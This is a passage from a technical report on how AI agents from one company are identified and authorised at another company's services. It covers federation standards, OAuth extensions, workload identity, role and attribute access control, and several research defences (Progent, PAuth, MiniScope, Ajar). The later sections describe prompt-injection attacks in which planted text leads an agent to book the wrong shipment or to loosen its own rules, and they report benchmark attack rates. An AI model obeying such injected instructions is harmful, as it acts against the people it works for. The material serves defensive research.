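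The directory's power over its members is harder to reduce. If it raises its fees or shuts Birch out, Birch can't move to another directory unless its customers move too. Syros and colleagues say that SAGA could have several directories, but nobody has yet designed the protocol for them to work together. Even a well-meaning operator can cause disruption. In April 2026 Microsoft announced in *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) that it would close the administration pages for its agent registry and collections on 1 May, and acknowledged the short notice. Customers who had registered agents through the old programming interface would have to register them again.

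*InterSAGE* (2026), a separate proposal for a global agent registry, compares such a registry to a certificate authority and says that deploying one would be difficult. The comparison understates the difficulty, because a SAGA directory is harder to replace than a certificate authority. The web has many certificate authorities, so if one misbehaves, browsers can stop trusting it and websites can get certificates from another. A SAGA directory holds every member's current policies, keys and budgets, and a replacement would need all of them before anyone could make new contacts.

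Removing the central operator creates other problems. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a way to spread the records over many servers, but Laws and colleagues point out that the design doesn't account for compromised servers. Such a server could leave Birch out of its answer, and checking record hashes wouldn't detect the omission.

Birch could do most of the gatekeeping itself by publishing a brief card, requiring a login for the rest and limiting how many requests each customer makes. It could no longer hide its agent's address, but hiding it offers little protection. SAGA is designed for agents with public internet addresses, which attackers can find by scanning, and every past caller already knows Birch's. The token does more to keep strangers out, and Birch's own agent issues it. Central control therefore suits individuals and very small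 firms, who can't run a secure server of their own, better than it suits a company like Birch. Birch would still need a reliable way to check who is calling, but it doesn't need a shared directory for that if it can trust Alder to confirm which agents are Alder's.

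## How can a service accept an agent that another organisation vouches for?

Birch can let Alder identify Alder's agents if Birch has a reliable way to get Alder's keys and believes that Alder manages its agents properly. This arrangement is called federation, and companies and universities have used it for their staff and students for about twenty years. Engineers are adapting it to agents in several ways, which differ mainly in what vouches for the agent: an industry body, the company's login system, or the infrastructure that runs the software.

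### How a person logs in at another organisation

Suppose a clerk at Alder wants to use Birch's customer portal. Two standards cover this case, Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) and the newer OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth. They work in nearly the same way:

1. The clerk opens Birch's portal and enters an alder.example email address. The portal sends the clerk's browser to Alder's identity provider.
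2. The clerk logs in there, perhaps with a password and a phone.
3. Alder's identity provider sends the browser back to Birch with proof of the login. Under SAML, the browser carries a signed document called an assertion. Under OpenID Connect, it usually carries a one-time code, which Birch's server exchanges for a signed ID token.
4. Birch's portal checks the signature against Alder's public key, checks that the proof names Birch as its recipient and hasn't expired, and opens the clerk's account.

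Birch never handles the clerk's password. If the clerk leaves Alder, Alder disables one account and the clerk can no longer log in at any partner. But administrators at both firms have to exchange addresses and keys before the first login. If *m* organisations want their people to use *k* services, they may need *m* × *k* of these exchanges, or 50,000 for 100 universities and 500 publishers' sites.

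Universities avoided this by forming federations. Each university or publisher joins once, through an operator that checks the applicant and publishes a signed list of all members' addresses and keys. The 100 universities and 500 sites then need only 600 registrations. National federations exchange their lists through a service called eduGAIN, so a student in Finland can log in to a service in Canada. Members also agreed on words such as "student", "staff" and "member", so a publisher can open its journals to every "member" of a subscribing university.

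Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* (October 2026) notes that agents have no equivalent in general use. Amazon requires visiting agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each request, which any program could copy. The older standards don't transfer directly either. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) judge SAML unusable for agents because it assumes a person with a browser session.

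### OpenID Federation

A university federation traditionally distributes one long list. OpenID Federation replaces it with short signed statements that a service collects when it needs them. In the version that Hedberg, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *OpenID Federation 1.1*, describe, the organisation at the top is the trust anchor. In freight, this could be a trade association. The association would vouch for Alder, and Alder would vouch for its purchasing agent. When the agent first contacts Birch, the check runs as follows:

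1. The agent gives Birch its identifier, which is a web address under alder.example.
2. Birch's server adds a fixed path to that address and downloads a statement the agent has signed about itself. The statement contains the agent's public keys, the details it wants Birch to use, and the identifier of its superior, which is Alder.
3. Birch's server downloads Alder's statement about the agent, which confirms the agent's keys.
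4. It then downloads the association's statement about Alder, which confirms Alder's keys.
5. Birch's server already has the association's key, so it can check every signature and expiry date from the top down.

These statements form a trust chain. Birch doesn't need an earlier agreement with Alder, and the association doesn't need to know how many agents Alder runs. Hedberg and colleagues avoid web certificates for signing the statements, because different computers trust different certificate authorities and attackers have compromised some trusted certificates.

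A superior can also limit its members with a metadata policy, a set of rules about the details they may declare. The rules in the association's statement about Alder apply to Alder and to everything below it. One type of rule, called subset_of, keeps only the values that appear on the superior's list. Suppose the association permits {quote, book} and Alder's agent requests {quote, book, refund}. Birch's server computes the intersection, meaning the values that both sets contain:

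{quote, book, refund} ∩ {quote, book} = {quote, book}

If Alder's own statement limited the agent to {quote}, the result would shrink to {quote}. A rule of this type can never add a value, but other types can add or replace values, so a metadata policy doesn't always narrow what a member declares. Alder can't remove the association's rule without breaking the signature, but Birch's software still has to apply the rule. The association can mark an unusual rule as critical, so that any server that doesn't understand it must reject the chain.

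The result limits what the agent may ask Birch for. Birch can still refuse the agent's bookings, and the limit works only if all three organisations mean the same thing by "book".

Hedberg and colleagues also use "trust" narrowly, to mean that two parties have established that they belong to the same federation. The standard largely does not cover confidence in a member's security or conduct. Trust marks, which are signed statements that a member meets some set of requirements, can fill part of that gap. The trust anchor can list who may issue each mark, but if it leaves a mark's list empty, anyone may issue that mark. Trust marks therefore have the same weakness as the attestations described earlier.

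*OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the first final version of the standard, came out on 17 February 2026. Version 1.1 followed in May and separated the parts specific to OpenID Connect from the general parts, so that other protocols can use the general ones. According to slides by Jones, developers tested 14 implementations against one another in Stockholm in April 2025 and nine in Amsterdam in February 2026. The second event was smaller and run by volunteers, so the lower number doesn't show falling interest.

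Alder and Birch would also need someone to run a freight federation. National research networks run the federations for universities, but a freight federation would need paying members to avoid the neglect that ruined UDDI's public directory.

### Cross App Access

If Birch already lets Alder's clerks log in through Alder's identity provider, the two firms can extend that arrangement to an agent. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, specify how, in a draft from the IETF's OAuth group. The informal name is Cross App Access, and its best-known promoter is Okta, a company that sells identity software. Suppose a clerk asks the purchasing agent to book a shipment:

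1. The clerk logs in to the agent's application through Alder's identity provider. The application receives an ID token about the clerk.
2. The application sends the ID token back to the identity provider and requests a grant for Birch's authorisation server. It lists the scopes it wants, such as "quote" and "book".
3. The identity provider checks Alder's policy. If the policy allows the request, it returns a signed grant that identifies the clerk, the application and Birch's authorisation server. In the draft's sample, the grant lasts 1,000 seconds.
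4. The application presents the grant to Birch's authorisation server. That server checks Alder's signature, confirms that the grant is meant for it and for this application, and finds the clerk's account. It then applies Birch's own rules, and may allow fewer scopes or refuse. If it agrees, it issues an access token.
5. The application calls the booking service with the access token.

The application can't send the ID token to Birch, because an ID token is meant only for the application the user logged in to. If services accepted ID tokens meant for others, any application a clerk had used could pose as the clerk elsewhere.

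Cross App Access lets Alder's administrator see and control when an outside application gives an agent a token. With ordinary OAuth, as Parecki explains in an interview with SC Media, a company's logs show the employee's login but not this later step. Cross App Access sends the step through the company's identity provider, which can log or refuse it. The clerk also sees no consent screen at Birch, so the agent can ask for "quote" first and for "book" only when it needs to, without interrupting anyone. The disadvantage is that the clerk cannot notice an excessive request, so Alder has to rely on its policy to block one.

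Parecki, who works for Okta, acknowledges that the application that issues an access token still sets its lifetime. Alder can therefore refuse new grants but can't shorten the life of a token that Birch has already issued.

The design depends on several relationships that must already exist:

- The agent's application uses Alder's identity provider for logins.
- Birch has configured its authorisation server to trust the same identity provider and to match Alder's users to accounts at Birch.
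- The application has a client identifier at Birch.

These conditions suit an established customer but rule out a carrier that Alder's agent has just found. The process also starts from a person's login, which is awkward for an agent that reorders steel at night. Parecki and colleagues allow but do not require the identity provider to accept a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential from an earlier login.

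For agents, the grant's most important omission is a defined way to establish which agent is acting. The grant has an optional field for an agent that acts on the clerk's behalf, but Parecki and colleagues leave it to later work to define how the identity provider should verify the agent and fill in the field. Birch may therefore learn which clerk and application are involved, but not which agent made the request.

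Of the routes described here, Cross App Access has the most visible commercial support. It was added to MCP in November 2025, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), and SC Media counts 25 companies among its early adopters. The Japanese technology site ITmedia reports that Ping Identity and Microsoft's Entra ID also support the underlying grant, and that Okta put its own product for agents on general sale in April 2026. Okta owns Auth0, so two of these accounts come largely from the main promoter, but support from Okta's competitors is better evidence of wider interest. According to the IETF's *Minutes 125 oauth* (2026), Parecki told the OAuth group in March that he planned no significant changes to the draft and that it was close to the group's final review.

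### SPIFFE and WIMSE

The purchasing agent that reorders steel for Alder at night needs its own identity. Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for identifying workloads (pieces of running software). In SPIFFE, the agent's identifier might be spiffe://alder.example/purchasing.

Otsuka and colleagues explain how SPIRE, the main software for SPIFFE, issues credentials. An administrator first records the properties a program must have to receive each identifier, such as the operating-system account it runs under, its cloud account, or a hash of its container image (the package that holds the program). When the purchasing agent requests a credential, a SPIRE program on the same machine inspects the agent's running process and compares it with the record. If they match, the agent gets a short-lived certificate or signed token. Another program on that machine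 can't get the agent's credential just by requesting it, and no configuration file contains a permanent password that a thief could copy.

Many organisations are still far from this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

Birch can verify the certificate if it has the public keys of Alder's trust domain. SPIFFE includes a way for two domains to exchange these keys, but the companies first have to decide to trust each other. Birch also has to rely on Alder's records, so if Alder registers its identifiers carelessly, Birch will receive valid certificates from the wrong programs.

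Even with careful registration, SPIRE checks the container and not what the agent is about to do. The credential, like an ANS certificate, stays valid even if Alder switches the agent to another model over the network or prompt injection misleads the agent.

The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) works on requests that pass through several systems. A TLS certificate identifies only the other end of one connection, so if Alder's agent sends its request through a gateway, Birch sees the gateway's certificate. WIMSE adds a proof token that travels with the request. The agent signs a new token for each request, covering details such as the request's address and time.

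This also protects against token theft. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares to cash because anyone who holds one can use it. But a thief who copies a proof token can't use it for a new request without the agent's private key.

WIMSE and OAuth may end up with different roles. In the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who include employees of AWS, OpenAI, Okta and Ping Identity, treat an agent as one more workload and argue that existing standards can cover it. Under the proposed division described in the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-wimse-01* (2026), SPIFFE and WIMSE would identify the agent, and OAuth would handle the permission that a user delegates to it. According to the IETF notes, Brian Campbell, who co-wrote the draft, suggested at a meeting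 in July that WIMSE be used inside a trust domain and OAuth outside it.

Under that arrangement, Alder's agent would use its SPIFFE credential inside Alder, and Birch would see only an OAuth token. *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (Rose and Thorgersen, 2026) links the two by letting software present a SPIFFE credential, instead of a stored secret, to an OAuth authorisation server.

Otsuka and colleagues rate workload identity as the most mature way to authenticate agents and report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. One company's deployment is good evidence that the software works, but it doesn't test how two companies would agree on whose keys to accept.

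### What can a service do with a client it never registered?

Under OAuth, a client's developer normally registers with each service in advance and receives a client identifier. Alder could do this with five carriers, but not with every carrier its agent might find. The problem is larger for MCP, since any AI application might need to connect to any server.

Dynamic client registration was the first remedy. The client sends the service its name and the addresses for receiving login codes, and the service returns a new identifier at once. Nobody checks the name, so a stranger can register as "Alder purchasing". Separate copies of one program may also register separately. Stytch, which sells login software, gives the example in its *Frequently asked questions* of 100 ChatGPT clients where there should be one. To block that program, Birch would have to find all 100 entries.

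A client metadata document avoids these duplicates. Alder publishes a small file on its own website, and the file's web address serves as the agent's client identifier. The file contains that address, a name to show to users, and the addresses where the agent may receive login codes. Model Context Protocol (2026) sets out what Birch's authorisation server has to check when the agent arrives:

1. It downloads the file from the address the agent gave as its identifier.
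2. It checks that the identifier inside the file matches that address exactly, so nobody can publish a copy of Alder's file elsewhere and use it.
3. It checks that the file lists the address to which the agent wants the login code sent. Otherwise an impostor could use Alder's identifier and have the code delivered to its own server.

Model Context Protocol's *Enable URL-based Client Registration* states that trust "flows from the client's domain, not prior registration". Birch can therefore write a rule for all clients under alder.example before any of them has contacted it. The owner of a look-alike domain can also publish a valid file, so Birch still needs to know which domain is Alder's.

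The file is weaker evidence for programs on people's own computers. These programs often receive the login code at an address on the same machine, which another program there may also be able to use. A malicious program could present a well-known application's identifier and pass the address check. Services can reduce this risk by requiring the program to sign with a key listed in the file, but a shared key can't stay secret in a program that thousands of people have installed.

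MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 recommends metadata documents and deprecates dynamic registration, which remains only for older servers (WorkOS, 2026). According to Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers*, a client tries an existing registration first, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already publishes its own metadata document and uses the document's address as its identifier (Zuplo, *Claude Code*). Under the new revision, a client must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another (Agentic AI Foundation). A later section covers security flaws in deployed registration systems.

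A metadata document and a trust chain can look similar because both start with a file on the client's website. With a metadata document, Alder vouches for its own agent, but nobody vouches for Alder. That is enough if Birch already has a contract with Alder, but not if Birch has never heard of Alder.

### Does an identifier name a program, a running copy or a sub-agent?

Suppose Alder runs 40 copies of its purchasing agent at once, and a prompt injection causes one of them to place absurd orders. If all 40 present the same client identifier, Birch has to block every copy or none.

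The problem is worse on platforms that run agents for many customers. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, says that services see only the platform's identifier, so they can't set permissions for one agent, trace an action to it or contain it after an incident. McGuinness, in *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients*, defines a client as the registered program and an instance as one running copy, such as a container that started 90 seconds ago with its own keys. A sub-agent, which another agent starts to do part of a task, also counts as an instance if it has its own keys.

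Each kind of identifier would help Birch with different decisions:

| What the identifier names | Example | What Birch could do with it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | Alder's purchasing agent | Keep an account, a spending limit and a record of past conduct | Can't isolate one faulty copy |
| A running copy | One of the 40 copies | Block that copy or trace a booking to it | May exist for only minutes, so it can't build up a record |
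| A sub-agent | A helper that compares quotes | Let the helper request quotes but not book | May use a different model and instructions from its parent |

McGuinness proposes keeping the program's identifier and adding a second one for the copy. The copy would prove its identity to the authorisation server, which would put both identifiers in the token and tie the token to the copy's key. In a rival IETF draft, the platform signs on behalf of its agents, which have no credentials of their own. This is easier to operate, but anyone who steals the platform's signing key can impersonate all its agents.

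*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) goes further by adding facts about the agent to the ID token. The token must give the agent's type, model and provider and an identifier for the running copy, and it can also list everyone who has delegated authority along the way. This would tell Birch much more than a client identifier alone. But Birch would usually have to trust Alder about the model unless the agent also supplied separate evidence, which the design recommends but does not require. Like McGuinness's profile, OIDC-A is one author's proposal.

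The IETF's OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this question together in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan, who followed the meetings, reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that engineers have not always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and one instance of it. She also asks what a service needs to know when an agent creates a sub-agent. She describes no agreed answer.

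She also doubts that every party needs all this information. A service may be able to confirm that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it. Identifiers that work across many services could also let those services combine what they know about that person. Alder has a commercial concern as well, since an identifier for each copy would show Birch how many agents Alder is using to compare prices.

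Agreement will probably take time. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) records a June meeting at which George Fletcher counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, which he said was more than one person can read. Bjorn Hjelm complained that people were using different words for the same thing, such as "agent" and "instance". Dick Hardt argued that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents and described a new protocol, AAuth, which had three deployments. Pieter Kasselman distinguished quick repairs to existing systems from replacements that could take nearly a decade.

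Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents need newly designed identity systems, because these cannot be derived by extending the ones built for people. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads the identity programme at NIST, said that respondents to NIST's concept paper were divided, but that more of them favoured building on existing standards (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, 2026).

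Adding a second identifier looks like the better choice here. A service that supports only the program's identifier can carry on as before, and one that needs to isolate a faulty copy can use the second identifier to do so. This still leaves open how much a sub-agent may differ from its parent before it needs its own program identifier.

### What a vouched-for identity leaves undecided

Birch may now know that the caller is copy 17 of Alder's purchasing agent and that it is acting for a particular clerk. These facts don't establish whether the clerk may spend €2,000, or whether Birch should let a customer's agent change a delivery address.

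Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, assessed existing systems along these lines in November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. She was discussing government services, but Birch faces the same questions. She rated the systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A way to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority was still "to be built".

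Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. Otsuka and colleagues point out that when a service receives a token from another organisation, the two have no shared scheme for interpreting the token's scopes. Alder's administrator might approve "book" with small parcels in mind, while Birch's system treats "book" as permission to order any load at any price. Universities could manage with a word like "member" because a publisher only had to decide whether to show an article, and a mistake did little harm. But a freight booking involves a price, a type of cargo and liability for damage.

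The grant in Cross App Access can carry structured details as well as scope labels. Alder's identity provider could state that the agent may make bookings of up to €2,000 to Norway, and Birch's server could enforce the limit. The two firms would first have to agree on the fields and their meanings. If Birch's agent then passes work to Cedar, it has to pass on the limits too. A later section on token chains covers this.

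Birch also has to set its own limits, whatever Alder approves. For example, it may need to stop an agent from seeing another customer's shipments or booking a truck reserved for regular clients. With hundreds of customers, Birch won't want to write those rules separately for every visiting agent.

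## Can roles bound what a visiting agent may do?

Birch could treat a customer's agent much like a member of its own staff, by giving it a role such as "booker". Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and a narrow role may read or change sensitive data outside its job. A role can keep Alder's agent away from Birch's payroll, but it is much less suited to limiting the agent to one shipment at one price.

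### The standard role model

Role-based access control (RBAC) gives permissions to roles and roles to users, and never gives a permission directly to a user. The US standard of 2004 starts from a set of users *U*, which can include agents, a set of roles *R*, and a set of permissions *P*. Two relations connect them:

- **User assignment**, *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R*, lists who holds which role. It might contain the pair (Alder's agent, booker).
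- **Permission assignment**, *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R*, lists what each role allows. It might contain the pair (create a booking, booker).

A user works in a session and activates some or all of its roles there. Alder's agent could activate only "quoter" while it compares prices and add "booker" when it is ready to order. The session then has every permission that belongs to at least one active role:

permissions of session *s* = {*p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* for some role *r* active in *s*}

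The standard also defines a role hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. If "booker" ranks above "quoter", every booker can also get quotes. Separation of duty forbids risky combinations of roles. The static form stops a user from holding too many roles from a given set, such as "files damage claims" and "approves damage claims". The dynamic form lets a user hold both but not activate them in the same session. Both forms are meant to bring in a second, independent judgement, but two agents that run on the same model may accept the same false claim.

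### Why would Birch need 1,200 roles?

Suppose 40 partner companies send agents to Birch. The agents perform six functions: getting quotes, booking, tracking, changing deliveries, downloading invoices and filing claims. Birch also sets five spending bands, from €500 to €50,000 per order. If every combination of company, function and band needs its own role, Birch has to maintain 40 × 6 × 5 = 1,200 roles. Some functions, such as tracking a parcel, cost nothing and don't need spending bands. If only booking and changing deliveries need them, the total falls to 40 × (2 × 5 + 4) = 560, which is still too many for anyone to check by hand.

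Under the standard model, Birch cannot limit agents by defining only 51 roles (40 companies, 6 functions and 5 bands) and giving each agent three of them, because each active role adds permissions. Birch needs each role to restrict what the agent may do, so that it can book only for Alder and only up to €2,000.

Attribute-based access control does this. As Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, define it, the service evaluates attributes of the user, the object, the action and the environment. Birch could write one rule that allows an operation if:

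- the agent's company is a current partner
- the shipment belongs to that company
- the operation is on the list for the agent's function
- the price is within the agent's limit

A 41st partner would require up to 30 more roles but no new rules. The second condition concerns a relationship between a company and a shipment. Relationship-based access control builds all permissions from such relationships. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) uses it for agents partly because it can also represent roles, as groups of users.

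Attributes make some checks harder. With roles, an administrator can read a membership list to see which agents may spend €50,000, but with attributes they have to evaluate the rule for every agent. The result also depends on who supplies the attribute values. Birch should keep the spending limit in its own records, because an error at Alder could otherwise raise it.

### How do roles cross from one company to another?

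The simplest method is role mapping. Birch keeps a table in which Alder's "purchaser" corresponds to Birch's "booker", and converts the role when Alder's agent arrives. Birch has to learn each partner's role names and notice when a partner changes what a role means. Mappings in both directions can also combine to grant extra permissions. If Alder's "trainee" maps to Birch's "booker", and Alder maps Birch's "booker" to its own "stock manager", a trainee could gain a stock manager's permissions by going through Birch.

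Freudenthal and colleagues designed distributed role-based access control (dRBAC) in 2002 for coalitions of organisations with no common administrator. Every role belongs to the organisation that defines it, so Birch's booker role is written Birch.booker. Birch signs a credential that lets Alder assign this role, and Alder signs another that assigns it to the purchasing agent. Birch's software accepts the agent if the credentials form a chain that starts with Birch. Credentials can include numbers, such as a price limit, which each further credential may lower but not raise. Birch can also subscribe to notices that a credential has been withdrawn and end a session already under way.

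The RT role-based trust language, which Li, Mitchell and Winsborough published in the same year, lets Birch write rules about roles that other organisations control. One rule could cover all 40 partners:

Birch.booker ← Birch.partner.purchaser

It means that anyone whom a partner of Birch calls a purchaser is a booker at Birch. Suppose Birch states that Alder is a partner, and Alder states that agent A is a purchaser:

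Birch.partner ← Alder
Alder.purchaser ← A

Birch's software first finds the members of Birch.partner, and here the only member is Alder. It then looks up each member's purchaser role and finds A in Alder.purchaser, so A becomes a member of Birch.booker. When Alder replaces the agent, it changes its own statement, and Birch doesn't have to change anything. Another type of rule requires an agent to be a member of two roles at once, so Birch could also insist that a freight association has tested the agent.

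RT roles can have parameters, such as a price limit, so one role can cover all five spending bands. The design also includes shared documents that define role names and parameters, which would help Alder and Birch agree on what "purchaser" means. Somebody still has to write those documents for freight. Both dRBAC and RT have been largely confined to research.

### A job is wider than a task

The role "booker" covers many orders over months, but Alder's agent only needs to book one particular shipment, for under €2,000, to arrive by Friday. The role's permission to book doesn't specify the shipment, the price or the date. Even if the role includes a €2,000 limit, the agent can still book the wrong shipment, or book the right one twice.

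A human clerk has the same excess permissions, and the employer relies on the clerk's judgement not to use them. An agent that obeys an injected instruction could use all of them within seconds. Adding more roles would not help, because a role narrow enough for one order would be useless for the next.

### OAuth scopes and Rich Authorization Requests

An OAuth scope is a label, such as "book", that limits what the client may do for a user. It doesn't replace the user's own permissions, so if Alder's account can't book dangerous goods, a token with the scope "book" doesn't let the client book them for Alder.

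Even choosing the narrowest scope can be difficult. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) analysed the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the scopes that permit each operation. Some Google operations accept any of 73 scopes. Xu grouped related operations into test tasks and looked for the smallest set of scopes that covered each task. There was no single smallest set for 3.2% of the Google tasks and 30% to 33% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services.

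For example, an agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two scopes. One allows 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to data. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations in 27 services. Neither scope covers everything the other allows, so the better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about damage or disclosure. Xu's tasks come from the companies' tables, not from agents' real work, so the percentages don't show how often a deployed agent runs into this problem.

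Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 addition to OAuth, replace the label with structured data. Birch would define a type called "freight booking" with fields for the shipment, the highest price and the latest delivery date. Alder's agent would then request a token for shipment 4471, with a highest price of €2,000 and delivery by Friday. If the authorisation server approves, the token carries these values, and the booking service checks every order against them.

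*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects that each call needs its own authorisation with every value already fixed, so users end up confirming every step. This is too strong for Birch's case, because a field can hold a maximum as well as an exact price. The objection does apply when a value depends on something the agent hasn't looked up yet, as in "pay a quarter of my bank balance". The paper also points out that finer labels, such as "transfer up to 500", multiply with every extra condition, much as Birch's roles did.

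### MiniScope chooses scopes for a plan

Somebody still has to work out which permissions a task needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate them from the agent's plan. They rank scopes in a hierarchy modelled on role hierarchies, in which one scope ranks above another if it allows everything the other does and more. The agent submits a list of the calls it intends to make, and a solver chooses the set of scopes with the lowest total cost:

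minimise Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

Here *x*ₛ is 1 if the solver chooses scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and each planned call needs at least one chosen scope that allows it. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new scope, either once, for the session or permanently. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

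Zhu and colleagues had a model write requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, and compared MiniScope's choices with those of language models. Three commercial models matched MiniScope 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. The comparison treated MiniScope's choices as correct, so it could not show whether a model chose better. Where several minimal sets exist, as Xu found, MiniScope's choice also depends on the decision to count operations. The commercial models, such as GPT-5, are more than a year old. Xu gave six newer models a list of grants to choose from, and they picked a minimal one 99% of the time.

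In a check of real products, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when its advertised tools needed 32. Its calendar connector requested scopes that allowed 12 when its tools needed 5.

Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many tasks MiniScope blocks. It probably blocks few, since it grants whatever the plan needs if the user agrees. By design it allows every call within an approved scope, so an injected instruction to book a different shipment would pass. It also requires attention from users, who had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, depending on how cautious they were.

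### Progent writes rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets finer limits than scopes do. A language model reads the user's task and writes rules about tools and their inputs, such as "allow *book* when the shipment is 4471 and the price is at most 2,000". Ordinary software then checks each tool call and blocks any that the rules don't allow.

The model may propose new rules as the agent learns more, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned in March that hostile text in a tool's output could loosen the rules. In the May 2026 version, a solver compares the old and new rules. If the new ones allow nothing extra, they take effect at once. Otherwise somebody has to approve them, which was necessary for 6% of updates.

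Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many tasks either way. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every loosening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

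### PAuth lets the service read the task

In PAuth, the design from *Beyond OAuth*, the service works out for itself what the agent should ask for. For Alder's order it would work like this:

1. An employee at Alder signs the text of the task, and software sends it to every service involved.
2. Birch's own language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software extracts from it the exact call that Birch should expect: book shipment 4471 at the quoted price, provided that the price is under €2,000 and the delivery date is no later than Friday.
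3. When the agent places the order, Birch compares it with the expected call. Any value that came from another service must carry that service's signature, so the agent can't invent it.
4. If something doesn't match, Birch asks the employee.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo. They also created 634 calls that no task required, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. It let 71 of the original tasks run without interruption and asked the user about the other 29, whose wording left something open, such as "add her to the necessary channels". After they rewrote the unclear tasks, all 100 ran without interruption. The result is good for precisely worded tasks, but employees won't always write that precisely.

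PAuth also shows each service the full text of the task. Birch, the carrier, would see the customer's limit of €2,000 before giving a quote, so it would have little reason to offer €1,400. With Rich Authorization Requests, Alder can get the quote first and then authorise only that price.

### What do these limits let through?

A low rate of successful attacks may mean only that the agent ignored the planted instructions. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers as PAuth, therefore introduces a tool that presents calls directly to a defence, whether or not an agent would make them. The paper uses AgentDojo's 97 tasks to generate 3,551 different calls, most of them unnecessary for the task. It weights unnecessary calls by the harm they could do, from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible payment.

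The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model behind each defence. The first and last rows are baselines that use the benchmark's answers.

| Method | How it decides | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Needed calls allowed, average per task | Tasks with no needed call blocked | Planted attacks it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | Allows the tools the task needs, with any inputs | 35.5% | 100% | 92 of 92 | 99 of 609 |
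| Claude Code's Auto mode | A model judges each call | 30.1% | Not measured | Not measured | 74 of 581 |
| AC4A | A model writes one policy per task | 11.1% | 71.5% | 47 of 92 | 46 of 609 |
| Progent | A model writes and updates rules | 10.3% | 90.2% | 70 of 92 | 34 of 609 |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each input came from | 9.0% | 70.0% | 37 of 92 | 16 of 609 |
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 8.1% | 96.1% | 82 of 92 | 25 of 609 |
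| Exact inputs | Allows only the correct inputs | 0.2% | 91% | 71 of 92 | 1 of 609 |

The first row comes closest to a role, because it limits the operations but not their inputs. It changes with every task, so it is narrower than any real role, yet it still allows more than a third of the weighted harm. Four of the five defences allow only about a tenth of it, and the differences among those four are too small to rank them on this measure.

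Progent blocked at least one needed call in 22 of 92 tasks. In a separate test with a working agent, it didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, presumably because the agent found other ways to finish. Progent also allowed calls it should have blocked, which matters more to Alder. One task was to raise a rent payment to 1,200. Progent's rules allowed that change, but also changes to 0 and 0.01. Rules like these would let Alder's agent book the right shipment at any price.

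PAuth was not among the five defences tested, so nobody has compared it with Progent on these calls. Sharma also helped to design AC4A, but AC4A's poor results suggest that the test didn't favour it.

### Does the mistake just move into the derivation?

Progent and PAuth check calls with ordinary software, but a language model first decides what the software should check. Arguably, this only moves the risk of error from the check to the choice of what to check. Progent's solver can prove that a new set of rules allows nothing that the old set forbade, but it can't prove that the first set was right.

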